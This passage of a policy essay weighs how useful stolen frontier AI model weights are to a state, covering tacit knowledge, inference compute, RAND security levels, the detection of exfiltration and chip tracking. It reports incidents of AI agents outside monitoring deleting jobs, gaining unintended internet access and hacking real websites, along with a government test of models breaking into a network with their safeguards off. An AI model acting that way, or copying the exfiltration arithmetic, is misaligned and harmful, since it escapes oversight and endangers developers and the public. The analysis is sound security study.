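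These cases are hard to interpret. The Soviet Union's four years included building a plutonium industry, so they can't be attributed to missing skill alone. Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos. Other countries' first tests all seem to have worked, which MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge as evidence against the strongest form of their view. They also point out that American designers had a motive to stress experience, since some were arguing against a ban on nuclear testing. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they accepted that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

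Pakistan may offer a cleaner comparison, because it reportedly had both a bomb design and the material. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis cites press reports that China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. He thinks the gift did little to speed up the Pakistani bomb, because Pakistan still had to learn how to build one. He concludes that missing tacit knowledge slows a weapons program but doesn't stop it.

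A thief who steals weights avoids most of this difficulty. The weights already reflect the researchers' judgement about what data to leave out or when to abandon a failing run, so the thief benefits from that judgement without having to understand it. MacKenzie and Spinardi pointed out that copying a computer program is much easier than writing it, whereas re-creating a skill may be no easier than developing it the first time. Copies of a weights file are also identical, while MacKenzie and Spinardi found that two bombs of the same design can differ, because suppliers change and workers fill gaps in the specifications in their own way.

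The thief still needs the skill to run and use the model. Serving software spreads the weights across many chips and passes requests through them. Other tools let the model search files, run code and check its own work over many steps. People also have to learn what the model does well and how to instruct it. Some of this knowledge may exist only inside the owner's company.

But skills like these can turn into products. Dennis cites PCR, a method for copying DNA. It once depended on the one technician in each laboratory who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. The same has happened with much of the software for running AI models, and anyone can download some of the leading packages for free.

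### How fast outsiders run released models

Openly released models are the best available test of how much skill a thief would need in addition to the weights. Chang's *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026) reports that Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. Three foreign hosting companies, Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks, offered support for it the same day. Huawei announced that K3 would run on its Ascend chips. The American company Cognition added K3 to its coding agent, Devin, and said it was the first open model to come close to the frontier on one of Cognition's tests. These announcements appear in 智东西's *Kimi K3开源！2.8万亿参数砸向全球，硅谷巨头看傻了* (2026), a Chinese technology news report.

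Outsiders also adapted the model quickly. About three days after the release, one firm published a converted version, *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, which stores most of the weights in a different number format. The conversion rounds the weights, which can make a model worse. The firm ran four benchmarks in full, and on each the converted model scored within two standard errors of Moonshot's published result. Differences that small can easily arise by chance, so the firm found no clear loss, though its tests could have missed a slight one.

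Outsiders had more trouble running Moonshot AI's 2025 model, Kimi K2. The company found that the model performed inconsistently from one host to another and that customers had no easy way to check. It therefore published a test for them, described in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, and the results it reported focused on how well each host's copy called outside tools. In the spring of 2026 it extended the project, writing in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that releasing a model is "only half the battle" and that the other half is getting it to run correctly elsewhere. Moonshot competes with these hosts to sell access to its models, so it had a commercial reason to publicise their mistakes. Such errors could still matter a good deal to a thief, because a model that calls tools unreliably may chat well but fail at long tasks, which are probably what a government would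 want it for.

A thief would also get less help than the hosts did. Moonshot worked with hosting companies and software maintainers before it released K3, so the hosts had at least eleven days to prepare. It also published a technical report and some of its infrastructure code with the weights. The owner of a stolen model would not answer the thief's questions, and the model might have an unusual architecture that public software does not support. A spy who reached the weights might also be able to take the owner's serving code, which would remove much of this problem. Without the code, a good team might need weeks or months to do what the hosts did in a day, though this is a guess. Even a year would be far less than the Soviet Union needed after it received the bomb design.

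Once a thief had a stolen model running, even poorly, the model could help improve the software it runs on, which is help the Soviets could not get from Fuchs's papers. Moonshot reports that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimisation, which means rewriting the small programs that carry out a chip's heaviest calculations.

### From a running model to harm

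Unlike a nuclear weapon, a language model has many uses, most of them harmless, so a government that stole one would still have to turn it into something that threatened other countries. China's military, for example, can get DeepSeek's openly released weights for free but still pays suppliers to build systems with them. Researchers at the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, have documented dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, according to Just Security.

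The work left after the theft depends on what the thief wants the model for. Cyber operations probably need the least, because the model writes code and the whole operation takes place on computers. The thief would still have to choose targets and make sense of what it found, but a state able to steal a frontier model presumably already has skilled hackers who would know how to use it. Defenders might have equally good models, which would reduce the thief's advantage.

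Biology involves more steps outside the computer, because someone has to obtain materials and carry out laboratory procedures. Written advice can be hard to use there without experienced people, just as a bomb design can be without an experienced designer. A state with a biological weapons program would already employ people with those skills, so the model might save them time without giving them a new ability. A small group without a laboratory would gain less from the advice than its quality might suggest.

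AI research is different again, because the thief would use the model to build a better one. A stolen model could propose ideas and write the code to test them, but the tests would need chips, and a much stronger successor would normally need another large training run, which would give inspectors something to detect. If the main danger is a state racing ahead to far more capable AI, stealing weights gives that state a better starting point but does not let it avoid verification entirely.

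These differences are a good reason not to treat every stolen model as a stolen bomb, but they do not make weights much more like a bomb design. Libya could do nothing with its blueprints until it had bomb material, whereas a government with a working model could start using it for several purposes at once and drop those that failed.

The thief would also escape the owner's supervision. A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts, but not when someone else runs the model on their own machines. Nevo argued that the owner could not rely on the restraints it had trained into the model either, since whoever holds the weights can retrain it. Similarly, a developer's safeguards do not necessarily carry over to models distilled from its own.

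### Ageing and parity

Newer models soon overtake stolen ones. Just Security puts the average gap between Chinese and American frontier models since 2023 at about seven months, so a Chinese developer that stole the best American model would gain about that much time. If it then made no further progress, the gap would return within another seven months. A country that started further behind would gain more, and Nevo thought a theft might be worth years to some attackers.

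A stolen model's age matters less if the worry is misuse rather than competition. Nevo's main concern was that someone could use a stolen model to do something terrible, and the owner releasing a better one a few months later would not prevent that. The bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1949 followed a four-year-old design and could still destroy a city. But some uses become outdated quickly. A model that is good at finding software flaws becomes less of a threat once newer models have helped defenders fix those flaws.

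A pause in frontier training would keep a stolen model among the best in the world for much longer, because newer models would be slower to overtake it. Suppose a treaty capped training at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a thief had a model that took 10²⁶ to train. If better methods kept halving the compute needed every eight months, somebody could train an equally good model within the limit after six or seven halvings, or about four and a half years. A treaty that also restricted research, as Barnett's proposal would, could lengthen that period. A pause would therefore make existing weights more tempting to steal, and a government that expected a pause might try to steal them before it began.

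The thief can at most match the model it took. The owner still has its own copy, may have a stronger unreleased model, and employs the people who know how to train the next one. This is why Aschenbrenner thought stealing a model without its recipe would do little for China. His argument is strongest when both sides are racing. Under a pause, the owner would have few lawful ways to use its recipe, so a thief with the same model would come much closer to matching the owner's capability.

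A weaker state may also aim for parity. The first Soviet bomb ended the American monopoly, though it did not put Moscow ahead of Washington, which had built many more. If one side of an AI treaty had the better model when it signed, the other could remove that advantage by stealing the weights, without training anything.

With identical weights, each of the thief's copies of the model could do what the owner's could, but the thief might not be able to run as many. Moonshot had the right to run K3 and knew it better than anyone, yet it stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch because demand exceeded its computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. A thief with too few chips would have the same problem.

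## How much computing power a stolen model needs

A thief can run one copy of a stolen model on a small fraction of the chips its owner used to train it. Running enough copies to matter strategically may take hundreds of times as many chips as running one, and for some purposes more than the owner needed for training. The argument's fourth premise is that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Whether that is true therefore depends on what the thief wants to do.

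### Rules of thumb for training and running

These estimates are rough, but they are good enough to separate a single server from a warehouse full of them:

- *memory = weights × bytes per weight, plus working memory*
- *calculations to train the model ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens*
- *calculations to produce one token ≈ 2 × active weights*

Active weights are the ones a model uses for a given token. Many recent models divide their weights into groups and send each token through only a few of them, so the active weights may be a small share of the total. All the weights must still be in memory, because the next token may need a different group. The number of chips needed to hold the model therefore depends on the total, even though each token requires arithmetic with only the active weights.

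The 2 in the last rule stands for one multiplication and one addition per active weight. Training requires the same work for each token in the data, plus a backward pass through the model to calculate how each weight should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much work, or 4 operations per weight, which brings the total to 6. Writing three tokens therefore takes about as much arithmetic as training on one.

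Working memory holds intermediate results for the text the model has already processed, so the model doesn't have to reprocess that text for each new token. The amount needed grows with the length of each conversation and the number of conversations running at once.

### A hypothetical model

Training an imaginary model with 200 billion active weights on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose the developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40 per cent of their maximum speed. Together they would do 4 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second and finish in 9 million seconds, or about 104 days.

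Producing one token with the finished model would take 4 × 10¹¹ calculations. Chips are usually less efficient at inference than at training, so this estimate assumes they reach only 20 per cent of their peak speed. A thief with 1,000 of the same chips could then produce about 500,000 tokens a second, enough to run 10,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each. That speed is realistic for a large model, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 generates about 62 tokens a second, according to *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works*.

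A tenth of the chips used for training could run 10,000 copies day and night for almost three years before using as many chip-days as the training run. A single copy would need only about a tenth of one chip's arithmetic capacity.

Training a model takes more computing power than the example suggests, and a thief avoids all of it. The example includes one successful run but not the experiments and failed runs before it. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. Each attempt is inference, so this stage can use a great deal of computing power.

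Running the model would also take more computing power than the example suggests. The figure of 500,000 tokens a second covers only what the model writes, but the model also has to process what it reads, which takes about the same number of calculations per token. An agent searching a company's files may read far more than it writes. Long documents add further calculations, because the model has to relate each new token to the text before it.

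Memory is the other big omission. In the simplest case, as Erdil explains in *Inference economics of language models* (2025), a chip has to read every weight out of its memory for each step of writing, and can do the arithmetic while it reads. The slower of the two sets the pace:

*time per step = the larger of (bytes of weights ÷ memory speed) and (2 × weights × requests ÷ calculation speed)*

Handling more requests at once adds to the time spent on arithmetic but not to the time spent reading weights, because the chip can use each weight it reads for every request. An H100 chip reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory. If each weight takes up two bytes, reading and arithmetic take equally long at about 300 simultaneous requests. A chip serving one request would spend about 1/300 of its time on arithmetic and the rest waiting for memory.

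This makes "one copy" a slightly misleading unit, because a thief with enough chips to hold the model can run dozens or hundreds of copies for little more than the cost of one, until the chips run out of arithmetic capacity or working memory. Extra chips are less useful for making a single copy faster, because chips that share a model have to exchange results many times for each token. Erdil shows that beyond a certain number of chips, these exchanges add more time than the extra chips save. A government with a large fleet of chips could therefore run many copies at once, but each would run at roughly the usual speed.

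### How many chips hold a real model

Companies generally keep the sizes of their strongest closed models secret, so estimates have to rely on openly released models. These are reasonable substitutes because the best of them are only about four months behind the closed ones, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

K3 was the largest known open-weight model when it came out. Its 2.8 trillion weights would fill 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot trained K3 to work with half-byte weights, which would fill 1.4 terabytes. The released files take up about 1.56 terabytes because some of the weights are stored in a more precise format.

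Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so six of them could hold K3. A standard server has eight, with 2.3 terabytes in total, which leaves about 0.7 terabytes for working memory. That might not be enough if many users sent very long documents. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot's description of the model, lists a limit of a million tokens of text at a time.

K3 has 104 billion active weights, so it needs about 2.1 × 10¹¹ calculations per token. If the eight chips were no faster than those in the hypothetical example, the server could produce about 7,700 tokens a second, enough for some 150 copies. B300s are faster, but the speed of their memory would limit each copy. A busy server's combined requests may use nearly all of K3's weights at every step, and eight B300s take about 25 milliseconds to read them all. Each copy would then generate about 40 tokens a second, even if the chips could do more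 calculations. Engineers can partly overcome this limit by having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check.

Moonshot advises commercial operators to use a much bigger installation, of 64 or more chips, and has not published a minimum, according to the hosting company Northflank. Most of the difference probably reflects what paying customers expect, such as quick replies at busy times and room for long documents. A spy agency could tolerate slower service.

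Other models released in 2026 need less memory than K3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes one with 400 billion. The French company Mistral published the trillion-weight Large 4 in October (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). The table shows how many B300s are needed to hold each model's weights, not counting working memory.

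| Model | Total weights | Active weights | Chips at one byte per weight | Chips at half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcee Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 6 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 10 | 5 |

Training Mistral's Large 4 took far more hardware than running it does. Mistral used 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips for about two months to train the model, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Mistral says that it trained its previous model, Large 3, on 3,000 H200 chips and that customers can run it on a single server, which normally has eight chips. By that measure, training took 375 times as many chips as running the model. This broadly fits Barnett's estimate for frontier models.

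The Arcee model is small enough to fit on one or two chips, but its developers trained it on 17 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's proposed treaty would forbid a training run of that size.

### What $168 of computing bought

A small amount of inference is already enough to do something governments care about. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which two OpenAI models tried to break into a simulated company network, the hardest the institute had built. Both succeeded in every completed run, without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

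In earlier tests the institute had planted a weakness for the models to find, but this time it did not. It had security experts review the network's design, and the models formed and tested their own ideas about how to get in. But some of the conditions helped the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that automated controls protected the network but no security team was watching it, so the test can't show whether a team would have noticed the models. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The network was also smaller than most real ones and had no cloud systems or human users.

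The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do, but a better one to what a thief could do after retraining the model.

OpenAI has not published GPT-6.2 Astra's size, but the hypothetical model allows a rough estimate. In 15.4 hours, one copy writing 50 tokens a second would produce about 2.8 million tokens, using 1.1 × 10¹⁸ calculations. Training the model would take as many calculations as more than 30 million such runs, or about 3 million if the model read ten times as much as it wrote.

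The $168 is an estimated price for using OpenAI's model, and a thief's costs would differ. A thief that devoted a whole eight-chip server to one attack would use about 123 chip-hours, which would cost about $250 at the $2 an hour that Erdil assumed for an H100 in 2025. Newer chips would cost more, but running several attacks at once on the same server would lower the cost of each. Computing would be a trivial part of an intelligence agency's budget. A million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 runs at the median price, although real targets would differ.

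Costs are also falling quickly. GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, needed a median of $429 and 42.6 hours for the same network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, though Thesis9 notes that more time or different instructions might have helped it. A thief who stole that model in the summer could have run it just as cheaply, but it would not have had this ability. The value of a small fleet therefore depends on the stolen model's abilities as well as the number of chips.

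### Uses that need a large fleet

Using the model across an economy would take far more chips. Suppose a government gave 100 million people access to the hypothetical model, and each used 10,000 tokens a day. That is a trillion tokens a day, or about 11.6 million a second. If demand were perfectly steady, the government would need about 23,000 chips, more than twice as many as the 104-day training run used. It would need more to handle busy hours. Erdil observes that the total cost of running language models for all their users has become comparable to the cost of training them, and sometimes greater.

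A state could save money by using a smaller model for easy work. But then the stolen weights would matter less, because the state could probably use a published model for that work.

AI research falls somewhere in between. A thousand chips could run 10,000 copies of the hypothetical model as researchers, but their experiments would need chips too. Training a fairly small test model, with 10 billion active weights, on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. At 40 per cent use, that would occupy all 1,000 chips for about 42 hours and leave none to run the researchers. With only one such experiment every two days, the 10,000 researchers would spend most of their time waiting. They could test many ideas on smaller models, or work on problems that need little training, such as making inference more efficient. But to match a leading company's research, the thief would probably need a fleet of chips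 much closer in size to that company's.

Any of these uses takes more computing power if the model has to reason at length. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and its user can run it many times on a hard problem and keep the best attempt. Suppose a direct answer takes 500 tokens and a reasoned one takes 50,000. The thousand-chip fleet could produce 1,000 direct answers a second, or ten reasoned ones. If every question needed 100 reasoned attempts, the fleet could answer one question every ten seconds.

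SemiAnalysis lists Moonshot's price for K3 as $15 per million tokens written. At that price, 100 attempts of 50,000 tokens cost $75, which would be very cheap for finding a flaw in a rival's military software but far too much for drafting a letter. A copy of K3 writing 50 tokens a second around the clock would cost about $65 a day, and 10,000 copies would cost nearly $240 million a year. Many governments could afford that, but few could divert the chips needed without anyone noticing.

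Modest computing power is enough to hack a limited number of targets, help an existing weapons program with technical problems, or study how the stolen model works. One server might be enough for a small team, and a few dozen would support a serious operation. A single B300 server is already about the size at which MIRI's proposed treaty would start to count chips. Supplying a whole population would take far more computing power, and it would be misleading to call the amount needed to overtake the country that trained the model modest.

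Even the small uses are a problem for a treaty that covers only large training runs. Scher and Thiergart expect that at some point substantial risk will come from running models that already exist, and they think governing AI would then be much harder. They also cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year as the year before, which would more than halve the cost of a thief's hardware in three years. Improvements in the software for running models would reduce the cost further, and the thief could use them as soon as it learned of them.

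## Whether a state could steal weights and whether anyone would notice

A few servers are enough to run a stolen model, but a state would first have to get the weights out of the company that holds them. Whether it could depends on how well the company protects them and how much the state is willing to spend. For a treaty, detection matters almost as much, because governments can respond only to a theft they know about.

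### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, provides the usual scale for judging how well a company protects its weights. It divides attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they could put into a single operation, and describes a security level to match each class, from SL1 to SL5. A company at a given level can probably stop attackers in the matching class and the classes below it.

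| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
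| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

States also have advantages besides money, such as legal cover and access to networks that their agencies have built over decades. Level 4 covers only their standard operations, so a government that made one company's weights a national priority could still expect to get past it.

These sums are small compared with the value of the weights. By the estimate quoted earlier, the computing used to train GPT-4 cost $78 million, nearly eight times the maximum budget of an attacker in the fourth class.

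RAND drew up its classes before AI models were much use for hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that AI has since narrowed the gap between state-sponsored attackers and individuals. If ten people with a good model can now do what used to take a hundred, a company could keep all its defences in place and still drop a level. The AI Security Institute's $168 break-in suggests this is a real possibility, although nobody was defending that network. Companies can use the same models to look for their own weaknesses, and they get the newest models first.

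### How well the companies protect their weights

In 2024, security at the leading AI companies was poor by most accounts. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies, had talked to insiders at several of these companies and found weak defences against espionage. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an essay on an online forum, put most developers at level 2 or 3. RAND judged that year that keeping out the most capable attackers would take much more investment.

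The companies have tightened security considerably since then. *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reports that OpenAI introduced stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of staff. OpenAI has also hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for threats among its own employees. It told American regulators that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to apply.

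Security at OpenAI and Anthropic hasn't been enough to keep out a capable state. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both companies at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter and notes that Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither had fully reached level 3.

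Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair complaint about the exact rating, since outside reviewers might miss controls the company has not disclosed. But they might equally miss weaknesses only its staff can see.

The objection makes little difference to whether a state could succeed, because Anthropic had already conceded in its August Risk Report that one could. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, explains that the company designed its current protections against criminals, activists and corporate spies. Anthropic treated sophisticated insiders, and states that chain together software flaws nobody else knows about, as out of scope, and added that no frontier developer can yet stop either.

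The company also expects the problem to get harder. It is adding computing power from several providers, some with better security than others. It has also been closing off other ways of copying its models, for instance by checking customers' identities and making distillation less effective. These measures make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

A standard for level 5 appeared in May 2026. Its first version concentrates on what takes longest to arrange, such as secure buildings, hardware and expertise. According to the standard, this work has to start now if level 5 is to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. Some of the requirements are far from current practice, and companies may need government help with those that resemble the security of state agencies.

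According to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Rosen thinks the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and limit what employees can see. A major drawback of these measures is that they could slow down research, so a company that adopted them alone would risk falling behind its competitors. This is a good reason to agree with Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, that the government should require stronger security from all of the companies.

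Even if work on better security began immediately, a determined state could still steal the best weights for at least another two years. It would keep any copy it made in that time, however good the security later became.

### Known incidents

No government or company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. Press accounts of the December reviews warn of the possible consequences of such a theft but do not report one. In September, American agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation, not of stealing weights.

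People have also gained unauthorized access to a model. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at companies that label data for it had exploited a flaw to get an access key. The key let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable, but no one took any weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route had been open for several weeks and that Mythos Preview was available through it for about two of them.

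The contractors were sending requests to a model that stayed on computers under Anthropic's control, so the model was not stolen. The company cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, which it could not have done to someone with a copy of the weights. The incident is more worrying as evidence about detection, since Anthropic found out from an outside tip.

An earlier breach at OpenAI involved information about its technology. In 2023 a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. OpenAI told its staff that spring, but the public did not learn of the breach until The New York Times reported it in July 2024. Messages between researchers may well contain algorithmic insights, but not weights.

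The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. States have had reason to steal weights for only a few years, and it took the public half a century to learn of Theodore Hall's spying. State hackers also get into networks that should be better protected than an AI company's. On 4 December The New York Times reported that hackers linked to China were suspected of using an AI hacking tool called Artex to breach sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

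Chinese companies' models still trail the best American ones by several months, which is some evidence that those companies don't have the American weights. But an intelligence agency that had stolen a model might well keep it from them, because a commercial product based on it could reveal the theft.

### Why a copied file is harder to notice than missing plutonium

Plutonium stolen from a plant is still missing when inspectors next take stock, even if the shortage is too small to prove. But copying a model's weights leaves the originals unchanged, so an inspector could check every one and find nothing wrong. Any evidence would be in records of the copying, if anyone kept them, or in the thief's possession.

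IAEA inspectors can measure plutonium without having to trust the plant's operator, but after a weight theft, the company holds the records. Foreign governments may learn of the theft only if the company or its own government tells them. The company might stay silent because it worries about its customers and share price, and the government might not want a rival to know what it had discovered.

A June policy proposal from Anthropic (2026) would define any unauthorised removal of weights from a developer's systems as a critical safety incident. A duty to report such incidents would make it harder for companies to keep quiet about them. It would not reveal thefts that companies had failed to detect, and the Chinese government would learn nothing from a confidential report to the US government.

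In one way, though, a weight theft should be easier to investigate than a diversion of plutonium. A state that diverts plutonium usually controls the plant, so it can falsify records and keep inspectors out, as North Korea did. An AI company whose weights are stolen is the victim, so it wants to find the thief and can search its own systems as thoroughly as it likes.

Whether an AI company would find evidence of stolen weights depends on what it has been recording. In one incident in Anthropic's August report, AI agents outside the company's monitoring deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared. If the agents had copied something instead, nothing would have been missing, and staff would have had no monitoring record to check.

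Other lapses lasted longer. For eleven months, a setting that turned off biological safety filters for contractors' work also turned off the log of what the filters would have caught. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during testing and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after trouble at OpenAI. None of these cases involved an attempt to steal weights, and the company may be better at monitoring its weights than at monitoring its own AI agents. It also chose to publish these failures, so they are no reason to think its competitors do better.

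### What might expose a theft

Network records are the most obvious place to look for a theft, but someone needs a reason to check them. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began uploading confidential files about the company's AI chips and software to a personal account in May 2022. According to the federal indictment, he uploaded more than 500 of them over the next year. Google searched his network activity and found the uploads only after learning, in late December 2023, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. A jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026.

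Ding's files were probably small enough to pass as ordinary traffic, but a model's weights are much harder to hide that way. The released files of Moonshot's Kimi K3 come to about 1.56 terabytes. Copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three and a half hours. If the company let only 10 gigabytes a day leave the computers that held the weights, the thief would have to go unnoticed for 156 days, and the company might have a better model by then. Anthropic lists ten controls for protecting its weights, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights.

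A limit that low would be practical only for a model that few people use. In the earlier example, a government's model served 100 million people and wrote a trillion tokens a day. A token of English text takes up roughly four bytes, so the answers alone would come to about four terabytes a day, more than two and a half times the size of K3. A thief who could disguise the weights as 1 per cent of that traffic would have the whole model in 39 days. The operator of a large plutonium plant faces much the same difficulty but can shut the plant down and take inventory, while the model's owner would have only logs from which to reconstruct last month's network traffic.

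People may be more likely to expose a theft. Decrypted cables and informers exposed most of the atomic spies, though Fuchs was discovered only after the Soviet bomb test. A theft on the scale of RAND's fourth class involves about 100 people, and more would learn of it when the state began to use the model. Any of them might defect, and foreign agencies might intercept their messages. But a delay as long as the one in Fuchs's case would do more damage with weights, because the thief could be using the model within weeks.

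A stolen model's behaviour could also reveal where it came from. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a language model called "miqu" online, and people who tried it soon noticed that it answered much like one of Mistral's unreleased models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed within days that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old version. Owners can make a stolen model easier to recognise by training it beforehand to give an unusual answer to a secret question.

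This worked because anybody could download miqu and talk to it. A spy agency would keep a stolen model on its own machines, and outsiders might see only its effects, such as a run of unusually skilful break-ins, which would be hard to trace to a particular model. Even if investigators obtained some of its outputs, a strong resemblance to Claude would not prove that anyone had stolen Claude's weights, since a model distilled from Claude would resemble it too. As distillation becomes more common, a thief could more easily use it to explain the resemblance.

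### Whether files are easier to guard than ideas

Weights ought to be easier to protect than most secrets. A physicist could leave Los Alamos with the main features of the bomb in his head, but no one can memorise 2.8 trillion numbers. Constantin mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room, which might pick up an important idea about training but not the model itself. A company can also keep its weights behind locked doors and strictly limit copying while still letting its researchers talk to each other, but it could hardly protect their ideas without restricting those conversations.

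A company with a limited security budget can probably do more to protect its weights than its algorithmic insights. Weight files are large, so defenders can look for theft by measuring how much data leaves the network. Size is less of an obstacle to someone inside the building, because a portable drive can hold a terabyte and a half. This is one reason controls on staff access matter as much as limits on the network.

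The claim that companies keep the weights in few places is more doubtful. Every server that runs a model needs the weights in its memory. In the example above, serving 100 million people took about 23,000 chips. If eight chips hold one copy, that is nearly 3,000 complete copies, possibly in many data centres belonging to several firms, and a thief needs only one copy.

The reply is stronger for models that a company uses only internally. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it does not plan to release. Such a model can run in a few buildings and send out very little data, so a low limit on outgoing traffic would be practical. It may also be the kind of model a state most wants. If a company could protect it well enough, spies might be able to steal only the insights behind it, and their government would then need to assemble the chips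 and train its own model.

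## What inspectors could still track after a theft

Once a state has copied a model's weights, inspectors cannot get them back or find out how many copies exist. But the state still needs AI chips to run the model, and these are physical objects that inspectors can count. Chips are therefore the most likely AI counterpart to the uranium and plutonium that inspectors track under nuclear safeguards.

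### A counterpart to fissile material

The table compares fissile material with three things an AI treaty might track: the computing used to train a model, the chips that run it afterwards, and its weights.

| | Fissile material | Training compute | Inference chips | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it scarce? | Yes | Yes, at the frontier | A large fleet is, a few servers are not | Only until someone copies them |
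| Can inspectors measure it? | Yes, by weight and radiation | Indirectly, from chips, power use and records | Yes, if they know where the chips are | They can check a known copy but not find the others |
| Does use consume it? | Yes | Yes, a chip-hour is gone once spent | No, a chip lasts for years | No |
| Does each further copy need more? | Yes, for every bomb | No | Yes, for copies running at the same time | No |
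| Does it have ordinary civilian uses? | Yes, mainly as reactor fuel | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The biggest difference, shown in the fourth row, is in making copies. Each bomb needs its own plutonium, so a state with a stolen design can build only as many as its material allows. One training run, by contrast, produces a file that its holder can copy a thousand times for almost nothing. A limit on training can hold down how capable the best models are, but it doesn't limit how many copies of an existing model people run.

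The number of chips a thief has limits how many copies of a stolen model it can run. In the earlier hypothetical example, each chip could run about ten copies, so a thief with 16 chips could run about 160. Inspectors who knew how many chips a state had could work out the maximum number of copies, as they can work out the maximum number of bombs from a stock of plutonium. The maximum for copies would keep rising, though, because better software lets the same chip run more of them.

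*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and their buyer, owners would report every resale or move, and officials would visit to check that the chips were still there. The paper argues that computing power largely determines what a model can do, just as the amount of fissile material influences the size of a nuclear explosion. The comparison is reasonable for training but works less well after a theft, when chips affect only how many copies the thief can run.

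Chips should be easier to control than uranium or plutonium in one respect, because they can be designed so that they can be disabled remotely. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) points out that manufacturers can build security into chips, for example by making a chip need regular permission to keep working. But most chips now in use were not designed to resist a government that has physical possession of them.

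### Counting chips from the factory onward

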